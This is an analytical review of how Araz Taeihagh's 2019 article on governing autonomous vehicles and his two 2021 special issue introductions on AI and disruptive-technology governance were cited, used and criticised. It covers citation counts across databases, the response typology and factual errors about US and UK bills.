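# The reception and influence of Araz Taeihagh's work on governing AI and autonomous vehicles

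## Araz Taeihagh, the three works and their citation counts

Araz Taeihagh is a public policy scholar who studies how governments deal with new technologies, including self-driving cars, artificial intelligence (AI), care robots and ridesharing. He is Dean's Chair Associate Professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS), according to an August 2026 NUS article. His training was technical. He defended his Oxford doctorate in December 2011, according to the school's profile page, *TAEIHAGH, Araz*. It presented a new approach to developing policies for socio-technical systems, such as transport networks, in which machines and institutions depend on each other. His early papers were on similar subjects. One from 2010 applied an agent-based approach to policies for cutting British transport emissions, and one from 2014 described a virtual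 environment for putting together packages of policies. He held posts at the University of New South Wales and Singapore Management University before joining NUS in January 2018. Lately he has written about the influence of large technology companies on policymaking.

Three of Araz Taeihagh's most cited works concern the governance of technology. *Governing autonomous vehicles*, which he and Hazel Si Min Lim published in *Transport Reviews* in 2019, compares government responses to the risks of autonomous vehicles (AVs), here meaning vehicles that need no human driver in some or all conditions. It covers safety, liability, privacy, cybersecurity and effects on industry, and classifies the responses on a scheme that runs from no response to adaptation. Taeihagh and Lim found that most governments had avoided strict measures and preferred non-binding ones, such as setting up councils and working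 groups.

The other two works are special issue introductions, articles in which a guest editor surveys a subject and summarises the papers that follow. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021) introduces an issue of *Policy and Society* on how governments and others steer AI. *Assessing the Regulatory Challenges of Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett, 2021) introduces an issue of *Regulation & Governance* and examines whether any general principles can guide governments when nobody yet knows how a technology will develop.

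Reviews and introductions tend to attract citations because they are convenient. An engineer who wants to support a sentence about the risks of AVs can cite Taeihagh and Lim, which covers five of them, instead of reading many separate studies. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, lists 137 references in the article. Introductions also attract citations because contributors and editors often cite one another. For example, the works citing the AV article in Exaly's *Citation Report* include five consecutive articles from the 2021 issue of *Policy and Society*, two of them by Taeihagh, and the introduction to the *Transport Reviews* issue in which the AV article appeared.

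### Basic concepts

Governance means all the ways a society steers a technology, including law, standards, guidelines and the conduct of firms. For example, a driverless taxi company has to obey traffic law, but it also follows engineering standards for brakes and sensors and has its own rules about when a car must pull over.

Much of the literature starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of law to fall behind the technology it regulates. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives the example of generative AI, which companies put into wide use faster than governments could develop policy and before many of its risks were apparent. Acting earlier is also difficult, because regulators know least about a technology while it is still easy to change. By the time they understand its effects, it has become hard to change, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

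Regulators also face an information asymmetry, because firms know more than they do about the firms' own technology. A car maker knows how often its software misreads a junction, while the transport ministry may know only what the maker reports. Asking more questions does not necessarily help. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to foresee a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

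Adaptive governance is a response to both difficulties. Governments repeatedly revise their rules and policies as new information comes in. A city might allow AVs on a few streets, study a year of crash records, and then enlarge or shrink the area. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "dynamic" regulation for much the same approach, in which a rule is one stage of a longer process and regulators try out different schemes and compare the results. Regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product under limited conditions while the regulator watches, work this way.

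Under hybrid governance, the state shares regulation with private or civil society bodies. Parliament might require AVs to be safe, for instance, and leave an industry standards organisation to write the tests. This draws on what firms know, but it also lets them help write their own rules. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations but that nobody can directly enforce. A ministry's voluntary code for AV trials is soft law, because a firm that ignores it pays no fine. Officials can write and change such a code quickly, which explains much of its appeal when technology is moving fast.

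### Citation counts

The three works have no single citation count because each database searches a different set of documents. CrossRef, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, counts links between registered publications. Semantic Scholar also includes papers outside that system. RePEc, an index for economics and related subjects, is far narrower. Its IDEAS page, *Araz Taeihagh*, warns that the counts come only from RePEc-listed works that software could analyse, so far a minority. The related services EconPapers and CitEc publish RePEc's figures for each article in *Details about Araz Taeihagh* and *Araz Taeihagh*, respectively.

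OpenAlex is an open catalogue of research in all fields. Rankless' *Araz Taeihagh* uses OpenAlex data to give a total citation count and a smaller "indexed" count, which leaves out citing papers that have no citations themselves. Google Scholar is also popular for counting citations, but outsiders have trouble checking its figures. *Google Scholar*, an article about the service, describes it as resisting systematic analysis by design.

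| Date | Database | AV article (2019) | "Governance of artificial intelligence" (2021) | *Regulation & Governance* paper (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after June 2021 | Publisher's count | – | 2 | – |
| Undated | Exaly | – | 83 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Exaly | 313 | – | – |
| July 2024 | CrossRef | 308 | – | – |
| April 2025 | RePEc, from CitEc | 49 | – | 13 |
| October 2025 | RePEc, from EconPapers | 64 | 22 | 17 |
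| October 2025 | Semantic Scholar | 470 | – | – |
| May 2026 | OpenAlex, from Rankless | – | – | 77 (indexed only) |

In October 2025, Semantic Scholar listed about seven times as many citations for the AV article as RePEc did. Both counts can be right, since most of the engineers and transport researchers who cite the article publish in places RePEc does not cover. RePEc's separate page for Taeihagh and Lim showed 62 citations in December 2025, two fewer than EconPapers had shown in October, but a difference this small means little.

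The October 2025 figures from EconPapers are the most useful for comparing the three works because they come from one database on one day. In those figures, the AV article has nearly three times as many citations as "Governance of artificial intelligence" and nearly four times as many as the *Regulation & Governance* paper. The AV article's age explains part of the gap, since it went online in July 2018, about three years before the other two. In May 2024, Exaly ranked it 21st among the most cited articles in *Transport Reviews*, tied on citations with a 2016 review of research on electric bicycles.

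The latest figure for the *Regulation & Governance* paper, 77 in May 2026, understates its total because it covers only indexed citations. Rankless listed about 3,600 citations across all of Taeihagh's publications, of which about 2,200 were indexed. At the same ratio, this paper's total would be roughly 125, though the ratio may well differ from paper to paper.

The articles have many more views than citations. In July 2024 the publisher's page for Taeihagh and Lim showed 83,242 views and the 308 citations, about 270 views per citation. The article is free to read, which must increase its views. The copy of Taeihagh that shows 2 citing articles already shows 2,064 views. A view records only that somebody opened the page, whether that was a civil servant drafting a rule or a student who closed the tab after a minute.

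Taeihagh's total citation counts vary just as widely. In April 2025, CitEc counted 310 citations to his work in RePEc, while Rankless counted about 1,500 in OpenAlex data. The OpenAlex figure rose to about 1,700 by September 2025, according to Rankless, and to 2,200 by May 2026. Over those thirteen months, the number of his papers in OpenAlex grew from 57 to 65, and the catalogue's coverage may have changed, so not all of the rise reflects new interest in older work.

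Few of the citations are self-citations. CitEc found 26, or 7.74%. That percentage is 26 out of 336, so the 310 citations appear to exclude Taeihagh's own. The proportion is similar for the AV article, where about a dozen of the first 160 or so citing works that Exaly lists are his, including both of the 2021 introductions.

The topics of the citing works matter more for judging influence. Rankless lists transport innovation, the ethics and social effects of AI, and smart cities as the topics of the papers that often cite him. Energy is prominent in RePEc, where about a dozen of the 40 citing works from 2024 and 2025 that CitEc lists deal with subjects such as hydrogen trucks, wind power and electricity tariffs. The likely reason is his 2020 article on China's energy transition, which had 44 citations in CitEc, compared with 49 for the AV article. His total citation count is a poor guide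 to his standing in AI governance because a good part of it comes from research on other subjects.

Even the AV article has citations from works on distant subjects. Exaly lists citing works on 3D object detection, vehicle stability in extreme conditions and whether self-driving cars will lead people to drink more. It also lists studies much closer to the article's subject, including one on AV regulation in Sweden and Norway and another on an adaptive approach to AV trials in Queensland.

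### Awards and rankings

*Transport Reviews* gave the AV article its best paper of the year award in 2020. This is the only honour that clearly belongs to one of the three works and reflects a journal's judgement, with no citation threshold in its title. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's profile of Taeihagh also reports that his work in *Regulation & Governance* and in *Policy and Internet* earned "top cited" recognition for 2021–2022. This label compares an article with others in the same journal over a short period, and shows that researchers cited it quickly. The profile does not name the recognised article in *Regulation & Governance*, where Taeihagh published three in 2021.

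According to *About Araz Taeihagh*, a profile on a Springer Nature website, he also appears in Stanford University and Elsevier's lists of the world's "top 2%" of scientists. He made the list for annual citation impact every year from 2021 to 2025 and the list for lifetime impact from 2023 to 2025. The lists rank scientists by a composite score. *Irani, Zahir*, a TopSciNet page about another scholar, shows the score's components: total citations, the h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each), an adjusted version of that index, and citations to papers on which the person was sole, first or last author. The page gives results with and without self-citations.

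The score does not depend on why a paper was cited. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Taeihagh's lifetime ranking in 2023 was in energy, so it is weak evidence of how his work on AI or AVs has been received. ScholarGPS, another ranking service, placed him third in the world in governance and fourth in autonomous robots for the five years to 2025. He does not build robots, so the robotics ranking presumably comes from his papers about governing them.

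Taeihagh sits on the editorial boards of *Transport Reviews* and *Policy and Society*, and *About Araz Taeihagh* also lists *Regulation & Governance*, so he is now on the boards of all three journals that published the works. Journals commonly recruit board members from among their authors. The seats are a sign of his standing in the field but have no bearing on whether an outside author makes good use of an article.

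### Passing mentions and substantive use

A citation count gives equal weight to a paper that builds on an argument and a paper that lists it among ten references for a commonplace. Only the citing text shows the difference. A paper on image recognition might open with the remark that AVs raise concerns about safety and privacy, and cite Taeihagh and Lim for it. This is a passing mention, because another review could be cited instead without changing anything else in the paper. Use is substantive when the citing work applies, tests, extends or disputes an idea, as a study of Norwegian regulation would if it sorted the government's measures with Taeihagh and Lim's classification or argued that the classification leaves something out.

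The titles of citing works help to find likely cases of influence but cannot confirm them. A study of AV policy may mention the article only once, in its introduction, while an engineering paper may present a design that addresses the risks the article lists. Influence on governments requires different evidence. A ministry that adopts adaptive rules for AVs may have drawn on its own experience or on other scholars, so resemblance alone does not prove influence. A policy document that cites the article is better evidence, although officials can also cite a work in passing.

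## How the 2019 article on autonomous vehicles was used and tested

Taeihagh and Lim compared national governments because earlier reviews of AV policy mostly dealt with one country at a time and did not sort government responses into a common scheme.

They searched databases such as Scopus and Web of Science for research published since 2000, pairing "autonomous vehicle" or "driverless" with words such as "hacking", "insurance" and "parking". They then searched for words such as "regulation", "bill" and "law" together with the names of nine jurisdictions where most AV development was happening: Australia, China, the EU, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They took further detail from government reports and news stories. The method section doesn't give the number of documents or a procedure for choosing between two plausible labels, so another researcher could repeat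 the searches more easily than the classification.

The article concentrates on five risks. Taeihagh and Lim cite estimates that human error causes at least 90% of vehicle accidents, so AVs could greatly improve safety. But software and sensors also fail, and people may take less care around a car they trust, for instance by not wearing seatbelts. Regulators had not agreed how safe an AV must be or how to measure its safety. Liability is hard to assign because the person in the car is no longer driving. After a crash, blame could fall on the manufacturer, a parts supplier, the software provider or a passenger who failed to use a manual override.

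Privacy is a concern because AVs record where people go, and journeys are so distinctive that removing names from the data may not hide who made them. Cybersecurity covers attacks on the car. Hackers have taken control of a Jeep's engine and brakes through its internet connection, and an attacker could send a car false satellite positions or blind its cameras with bright lights. The last risk, industry influence, is mainly the loss of driving jobs. One simulation suggested that with autonomous taxis Berlin would need only a tenth of its taxi fleet.

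Taeihagh and Lim left out risks to do with congestion, land use, the environment and government revenue because governments had paid them too little attention. This is reasonable for an article about government responses, but it means the article doesn't cover the risks that governments had done least to address.

### The typology and its origin

The classification of responses comes from a study of Uber and its Southeast Asian rival Grab. In *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing*, Li, Taeihagh and de Jong (2018) drew five types of response from the literature on risk and used them to classify what Singapore's government did between January 2013 and January 2018. They interviewed seven people, including two officials and a taxi driver, and read news reports and parliamentary debates. The government's response to ridesharing changed over time. At first it left the companies alone, which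 they classed as no response. Later it stopped Grab from running a carpooling service across the border to Johor Bahru in Malaysia, which they classed as prevention.

Taeihagh and Lim kept the five responses and four of the five risks from the ridesharing study. Cybersecurity replaced automation, which is hardly a separate risk in a study of AVs. The examples below are theirs.

| Response | What the government does | AV example |
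|---|---|---|
| No response | Takes no specific action, or puts off a decision | The US federal government sets no nationwide rules on AV liability and insurance |
| Prevention | Tries to stop the risk from arising, for instance with a ban | An authority temporarily closes certain routes to AV tests after a safety concern |
| Control | Accepts that the risk exists and limits it with formal rules | Singapore requires AVs to pass a safety assessment before road tests |
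| Toleration | Prepares the system to perform acceptably in a wide range of situations | A UK bill sets out who is liable after an accident in many different circumstances |
| Adaptation | Improves the system's capacity to learn and change | Australia's National Transport Commission asks interested parties to comment on four options for regulating AV safety |

Adaptation in this sense is broader than adaptive governance because it includes consulting the public and sharing decisions, even if nobody has yet revised a rule.

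Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020) later added a sixth response, precaution, to the typology in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*. Precaution covers cases where officials cannot estimate how likely a harm is but its consequences could be severe. They also listed indicators for each response, such as "preventing or banning" for prevention, so that researchers could apply the typology more consistently when comparing countries. The AV article came out before this version and uses neither the sixth category nor the full list of indicators.

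### Responses in nine jurisdictions

Taeihagh and Lim summarise their results in a table covering eight countries and the EU. The table leaves out industry influence, although the article discusses that risk at some length.

| Jurisdiction | Cybersecurity | Privacy | Liability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No response | Light control, adaptation | Light control | Light control, adaptation |
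| China | Control | Control | No response | Prevention, light control |
| EU | Light control | Control | No response | Light control |
| Germany | No response | Light control, control | Light control, control | Control |
| Japan | No response | Control | Light control | Prevention |
| Singapore | Control, adaptation | Control | Light control | Control |
| South Korea | No response | Light control | No response | No response |
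| UK | Adaptation | Light control | Toleration | Light control |
| US | Control | Control | No response | Light control |

"Light control" is the most common label, appearing in 14 of the 36 cells. Taeihagh and Lim add it to the typology's five responses to cover soft law, such as the British code of practice for AV testing. Full control appears in 12 cells, no response in nine, adaptation in four, prevention in two, and toleration in one, which covers the UK's approach to liability.

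The table supports the article's conclusion that most governments avoided strict measures, and does so more strongly than the 12 cells of full control suggest. Nine of those cells are in the privacy and cybersecurity columns, and seven of the nine rest on general laws about data or computer security that would exist without AVs, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and China's Cybersecurity Law. Binding rules on AVs themselves were rare. Singapore had them for safety in road tests, and Germany had passed a law in June 2017 that required a black box in every AV and made manufacturers responsible for crashes caused by a system failure.

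The table would have made governments look less active if it had included a fifth column for industry influence. Taeihagh and Lim say that most of the nine governments had not responded to the threat to jobs. Singapore was the exception, with programmes to retrain workers. If "most" means at least five, "no response" would appear in 14 or more cells, at least as many as "light control" does in the published table.

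### Bills described as laws

The other two cells of full control in those columns belong to the US and depend on the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act, or SPY Car Act. Taeihagh and Lim describe it as enacted legislation that lets owners stop most data collection and requires cars to detect and stop hacking attempts. The bill never became law. The official record from US Congress (2017) shows only that it was introduced in the Senate and referred to a committee, both on 21 March 2017. It "died in committee", according to *US SB680* (2017), a page on the legislation-tracking website LegiScan.

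Without the bill, nothing in the article supports the label for US privacy, so that label changes to "no response". The label for US cybersecurity changes to "light control", because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had published voluntary guidelines and set up a research department and an internal working group on cybersecurity.

Taeihagh and Lim also write that the UK had passed the Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill, which made insurers automatically liable for deaths and damage in accidents caused by insured AVs. The bill did not become law. It "fell with the general election" that year, an MP said in the House of Commons debate *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2017), and the UK Parliament's page *Vehicle Technology and Aviation Bill* (2017) still lists the Commons text of 22 February 2017 as the current version. The mistake may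 come from UK Parliament's (2017) announcement in March 2017 that the bill had "passed Second Reading", an early stage at which MPs debate a bill's general principles before a committee examines the details.

The article's error about Britain is mostly one of timing. The government put the insurance measures into a new bill, and in October 2017 the minister told MPs that the government had improved the definition of an automated vehicle. The bill reached its third reading in the House of Lords on 13 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Lords examines Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2018). *Transport Reviews* accepted the article ten days later and published it online on 11 July. The bill became law on 19 July as the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018). Within two weeks of the article's publication, the UK therefore had an insurance law much like the one it describes,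 under a different name.

The right label for the UK in June 2018 depends on what the table measures. If it measures a government's chosen approach, toleration is defensible, because ministers had backed the same insurance scheme through two bills. If it measures law in force, the UK should be labelled light control, as Australia was for a timetable of planned reforms, and toleration would no longer appear in the table. That measure would also put Germany ahead of the UK, which Taeihagh and Lim present as the leader, because Germany had already changed its law on AV liability and the UK had not.

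The SPY Car Act's three sponsors were Democratic senators, and Republicans held the White House and Congress at the time, so the bill is poor evidence of the federal government's approach.

The corrected table, which counts only laws in force, has light control in 16 cells, full control in ten and no response in ten. The errors therefore understate the article's main finding. They matter more to anyone who relies on the article for a particular country. The US has full control of two risks in the published table but of none in the corrected one. The abstract is more accurate on this point, since it describes the US only as "introducing" legislation on privacy and cybersecurity.

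Taeihagh and Lim say that a third bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, clarified the division of power between the federal government and the states in late 2017, and allowed states to enforce safety standards on AVs only if these were identical to federal ones. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB3388* (2017). This weakens the article's suggestion that states were losing their authority over AVs. It doesn't change the table's label of light control for US safety, which rests on voluntary federal guidance.

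All three mistakes concern whether a law was proposed or passed. The search terms may have contributed, since they included both "bill" and "law" and a keyword search returns proposals along with statutes.

### Changes in the law since 2018

Much of the table was bound to go out of date quickly. Germany intended to revise its AV law within two years, Australia planned to review its driving laws by 2018, and Singapore's regulatory sandbox for AV trials was to run for five years from 2017.

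Under the UK's 2018 Act, the transport secretary keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. Insurers pay the victims of accidents that these vehicles cause, so an injured person does not have to sue a car maker. The insurers can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Out-Law's *Driverless cars insurance laws receive Royal Assent* (2018) reported that most of the Act could not take effect until ministers made further regulations. The Department for Transport told Out-Law that no vehicle on public roads yet met the Act's definition, so Parliament had acted before the technology arrived, which is the reverse of the pacing problem.

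In 2024 the UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Bill after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain. The bill requires AVs to pass a self-driving safety test and creates a new regulatory and liability scheme, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Automated Vehicles Bill passes through UK Parliament*. In 2018 Taeihagh and Lim had classified the UK's approach to AV safety as "light control" because its code of practice was voluntary. The compulsory test moves the UK to full control.

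The table is useful as a record of how governments behaved before they had much experience of AVs, and its categories can still describe newer laws. It is not a reliable source for current British law.

### Problems with the categories

The clearest overlap is between control and toleration. Taeihagh and Lim call the German liability law "similar" to the British one but label it control because it is less clear about drivers' duties and about who owns the data in the black box. The definitions of the two responses do not mention clarity, which depends on how well a law is drafted. Li and colleagues later listed "regulation" as a sign of control and "reform of existing regulations" as a sign of toleration, but an act that extends compulsory motor insurance to AVs fits both.

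Prevention is also hard to separate from control. Japan's draft rules for AV tests required police approval and a licensed driver in the vehicle, and Taeihagh and Lim class them as prevention because human oversight was meant to avoid accidents. Singapore also required a human driver by default, along with a safety assessment, but they class its rules as control. One difference is that Singapore would waive the driver requirement once a vehicle was shown to be competent. Neither country banned AV tests, so under the 2020 indicators Japan's rules look more like control or precaution.

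What counts as "no response" is a larger problem. According to the table's notes, Germany had working groups studying cybersecurity, South Korea had a council to coordinate AV policy, and the EU had researched liability and recommended an insurance scheme. The table marks all three cases "no response", but the abstract lists councils and working groups among the most common responses. Readers who count working groups as responses will therefore find much more activity in the table.

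Consultation is also treated unevenly. Australia is labelled "adaptation" for both safety and privacy because it requested public comment. Singapore held a public consultation on its data protection law in 2017 but is labelled only "control" for privacy.

The best reply to these objections is that the typology was meant as a practical aid to analysis, never as a precise measuring instrument. Li and colleagues called the responses a "heuristic tool" in their 2018 ridesharing study. Six cells in the AV table have two labels, so Taeihagh and Lim recognised that governments combine approaches. They also described each measure, which lets readers disagree with a label and choose another. This is a good defence of using the typology to organise a discussion, but a weaker one of using it to compare countries, because a difference in labels may come from the classification and not from the policies.

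Another limitation is the article's focus on national governments. In the US, states license drivers and vehicles, and most had begun to address AV liability by revising their definitions. The table still lists the country as "no response" on liability and puts the states' activity in a note. The only city in the table is Singapore, which is also a country, so its government can both set national law and manage individual test routes. Elsewhere, several levels of government share those powers. Taeihagh and Lim state their national focus, so the omission limits what the article can show but is not an error.

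The article discusses political motives more than the table suggests. It links Britain's relaxed approach to testing with an industrial strategy to attract investment and skilled jobs, and China's support for AVs with its ambition to lead in AI. But a label such as "light control" does not show whether a government is cautious about regulating too early or wants to please manufacturers.

### Extensions and citations

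Taeihagh and his co-authors made their most important change to the work in 2020, when they revised the typology into a general scheme for public policy that was not specific to transport. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *An examination of discrimination and safety and liability risks*, studied the algorithms that make decisions in AVs. The original article had raised this subject but not resolved it, noting that nobody had settled how a car should choose between harms in an unavoidable crash. Icasiano and Taeihagh (2021), in *Governance of the Risks of Ridesharing in Southeast Asia*, returned to the industry for which the typology was designed and widened the study from Singapore to Southeast Asia.

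Later research on AVs in Singapore uses the article's five risks substantively, as part of its framework for analyzing the government's strategy and its capacity to carry it out. This research examines one country in more depth than the article's table of nine jurisdictions could, but it accepts the list of risks without testing whether others matter more.

Taeihagh makes less use of the AV article in "Governance of artificial intelligence". He cites it in passing, along with another work, for the prediction that automation will displace millions of jobs, unevenly within and between countries. The AV article does discuss job losses, the only one of the five risks that the table omits.

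Research on AV governance in Europe cites the article for the shortage of country-specific analysis of governance strategies, a point Taeihagh and Lim made in their introduction to justify their own study. The citation helps establish a need for more research without applying the typology or checking any of the labels.

In a small sign of interest outside universities, an Irish actuaries' website holds a copy of Taeihagh and Lim in a folder named "erm-resources", probably short for "enterprise risk management resources". AV liability matters to actuaries because it affects who needs insurance and what it should cost. The copy shows that somebody thought the article worth keeping for the profession, but it doesn't show that any actuary used it to set a premium.

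## How "Governance of artificial intelligence" was used and criticised

Taeihagh wrote "Governance of artificial intelligence" to introduce seven papers on AI and robotics, after a workshop in August 2019. The article extends the subject of his AV study to AI in general, but it does not compare countries or classify what governments have done. Most of it reviews other people's research, which Taeihagh uses to argue why ordinary regulation works poorly for AI and what governments might do instead.

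### The argument

The first risk is to safety. An AI system learns from examples and can fail in situations those examples did not include, which engineers call corner cases. Taeihagh mentions fatal crashes of partly automated Teslas that misread conditions that had not come up in testing. Developers can simulate many such conditions but cannot anticipate them all. As with AVs, people may also take less care around a machine they trust.

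Existing law on liability for accidents mostly treats a machine as a tool under a person's control. But a system that learns can change its own rules, and its operator and maker may be unable to foresee a harmful decision. Making manufacturers pay for every such decision would protect victims but might discourage improvements to the technology.

Another concern is bias, because an algorithm that learns from past lending decisions can reproduce the discrimination in them. Deleting race or gender from the data may not solve this, because the algorithm can infer them from other variables. Taeihagh also covers surveillance, the loss of human control over decisions in care and in war, and unemployment. He reports that routine middle-skill jobs are most at risk.

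These risks are hard to govern partly because even experts often cannot explain how a complex system reached a decision. Simplifying the algorithm makes it easier to explain but can make it less accurate. Firms also keep algorithms secret to protect themselves from hackers and competitors. EU data protection law requires explanations of some automated decisions, but Taeihagh doubts that the explanations help people without technical knowledge. A small change in input can also produce a very different decision, so a system that behaves well in a regulator's tests may still behave badly in use.

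Information asymmetry makes all this worse, because regulators who know less about AI than companies such as Google and Microsoft tend to write vague laws. Lawmakers sometimes leave rules loose on purpose so that programmers can keep improving their code, but this also makes it easier for them to avoid responsibility for what the code does.

Many governments and industry bodies have turned to soft law. Taeihagh accepts that it is quick to change but finds it too weak, because firms can ignore it and guidelines may treat the same technology differently across sectors. He also worries that large technology companies influence who writes the guidelines, since they lobby governments and sit on their expert groups. Regulators who depend on a company's expertise risk regulatory capture, in which they come to serve the industry they oversee.

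He therefore turns to adaptive and hybrid governance. His examples of adaptive governance include laws that require regular risk assessments, and regulatory sandboxes for testing new liability rules. One form of hybrid governance is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the state makes them comply.

Taeihagh reports the growing support for adaptive approaches more than he argues for them. He writes that they are "purported to be advantageous" and gives no case in which one worked better than conventional regulation. He also says researchers still need to study how to put the proposed frameworks into practice.

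The recommendation does not fit well with the criticism of soft law. Taeihagh counts guidelines written with the affected groups as adaptive governance, although nobody can enforce those either. Hybrid governance gives companies a larger role in regulation, although he has just warned that they have too much influence. His safeguard, taken from Leiser and Murray (2016), is "ongoing assessment of the balance of power" between public and private bodies. He does not say who should make this assessment or what they should do if they find that companies are too powerful.

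Many steps in the argument come from earlier work. Taeihagh relies on Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017) for the points that companies have an advantage over regulators, that the resulting laws are vague and that regulators risk being captured. His own contribution is mainly to bring these points together for public policy readers.

### The limit to narrow AI

Taeihagh restricts the article and the special issue to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform tasks in limited domains such as chess or speech recognition. He expects AI to eventually match or surpass people across many different contexts, but does not discuss how to govern such AI. This was a common choice in June 2021, seventeen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

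The limit matters because much of the analysis assumes that a system has a known use. A regulator can ask the maker of a care robot to assess the risks of using it in a nursing home. But the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, because people may use it for tasks as different as drafting contracts and writing computer code.

Reuel and Undheim (2024) write in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that the EU ran into this problem while drafting its AI Act. The original proposal sorted AI systems into tiers of risk. General-purpose models did not fit, because they mostly enable other applications and may do no direct harm themselves, so legislators had to add a clause about them midway through the negotiations.

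### The special issue

Two of the seven papers examine AI strategies. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues study how 49 policy documents present governance as a way to resolve public controversies about AI. Radu compares national strategies. Gahnberg argues that "intelligence" is vague and that regulators should look at the authority people delegate to a system. Two papers are about care robots, one in Singapore and one in Australia and New Zealand. Leiman asks whether Australian law can cope with automated cars, since it often compensates injured people only if somebody was at fault.

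Di Porto and Zuppetta come closest to detailing a hybrid scheme. They argue that EU law leaves it to online platforms to explain their algorithms to customers who cannot understand the explanations. They want regulators to work with platforms and consumers to develop clearer disclosures.

The introduction is not always a reliable guide to the papers. Taeihagh writes that Ulnicane and colleagues used more than 60 AI strategies, but their abstract gives the number as 49 documents. He may have worked from an earlier draft.

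The earliest citations came from other articles in the same issue, so they are not evidence of outside interest. Ulnicane and colleagues list the introduction in their references under what was presumably its working title, "The governance of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics".

### Use by later authors

Nah and colleagues (2023) make substantive use of the article in explaining why generative AI is hard to govern. The passage, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, gives Taeihagh's reasons in his order: opaque and unpredictable algorithms, scattered data, and companies that know more than regulators. They cite "Governance of artificial intelligence" for the point about data and the *Regulation & Governance* paper for the point about companies.

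Nah and colleagues apply an argument about narrow AI to a technology that Taeihagh had not discussed, and they do not ask in the passage whether it still fits. They also change one of its steps. Taeihagh had written that lawmakers may avoid detailed rules for programmers in order to leave room for experiments, but Nah and colleagues say lawmakers cannot write such rules because they lack information. Taeihagh took the point about scattered data from Janssen and colleagues (2020), so the citation credits him for work he was summarising.

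In October 2021, Angshuman Kaushik summarised Taeihagh's article section by section for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, and called the path it sets out for governments "feasible and pragmatic". The summary brought the article to readers outside universities within months of its publication. But Kaushik does not test the argument or notice the tension between the article's warnings about companies and its support for hybrid governance.

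Reuel and Undheim reach much the same conclusion as Taeihagh, but they take adaptive governance from research on environmental management. Their section defining it for AI cites several studies of adaptive policymaking but nothing by him. Their version is stricter. Because they consider soft law insufficient, they would impose binding minimum safety standards and revise them as knowledge improves. They list regulatory capture among the dangers of adaptive governance itself, whereas Taeihagh raises it mainly as an objection to self-regulation.

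### Works that do not cite it

The most telling omission is in *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* on the governance of AI seventeen months after Taeihagh's article appeared. Its reference list includes nothing by him and none of the seven papers in his issue, although one of the papers it introduces compares AV regulation in the UK and South Korea, two of the countries in Taeihagh and Lim's table.

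The two introductions overlap a good deal. Both stress that how policymakers frame AI shapes the rules they write, and both discuss private bodies' growing role in regulation. They also share sources, including a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. The European issue had its own workshop in February 2020, so it was under way well before Taeihagh's came out. The omission most likely occurred because two groups of scholars were working on the same questions separately.

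Büthe and colleagues also see opacity differently from Taeihagh. They point out that most people do not understand how their water supply works, but accept it because it seems to work and somebody is accountable when it fails. They suggest that people might accept AI for the same reasons, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, opacity is a smaller obstacle than Taeihagh suggests, provided that accountability works. That condition may be hard to meet, since he doubts that current law can determine who is responsible for an AI system's decisions.

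They mainly propose regulating the uses and abuses of AI more than the technology itself. A government could, for example, loosen restrictions on analysing medical data and forbid insurers to refuse people because of their health. This would avoid some of the difficulty of writing technical rules for a technology that keeps changing. It works less well when a regulator cannot foresee the uses, as is usual with general-purpose models.

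A more recent example is *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which proposes a society-centred framework for AI governance. Its reference list has nothing under Taeihagh's name, though it includes "Politics and policy of Artificial Intelligence", a 2023 article from the *Review of Policy Research*. One missing reference means little in such a large field, but it shows that scholars can write about AI governance and public policy without treating his article as essential.

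Taeihagh's work also appears to have had limited influence on research on advanced AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) catalogues technical problems that regulators need to solve, such as how to verify a computer chip's location or prevent the theft of a model. Its comparison with earlier overviews of AI governance cites Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and a 2023 review by Birkstedt and colleagues, but not Taeihagh.

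Taeihagh himself cites some of this literature, including Dafoe's agenda as a source on the growing calls for new forms of governance, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) on whether to centralise international governance of AI. He also cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, but uses their work to distinguish narrow from general AI and to discuss the problem of corner cases.

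### Critiques of risk management

Regine Paul, a professor of government at the University of Bergen, argues in *Can critical policy studies outsmart AI?* (2022) that treating AI regulation as rational risk analysis, which is common in public policy, is conceptually flawed and bad for democracy. She wants researchers to uncover the values behind AI policy and to study how it affects inequality and power. For instance, an official who rates a system for detecting welfare fraud as "low risk" has already judged how much a false accusation matters.

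Paul later applied this criticism to the EU in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024). Paul argues that rational problem-solving does not fully explain the European Commission's "risk-based" rules, and connects them with the aim of building a competitive common market for AI. In *Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence*, Carmel, Paul and Cobbe observe that popular accounts of AI's merits in public services often clash with its limitations and illegal effects in practice.

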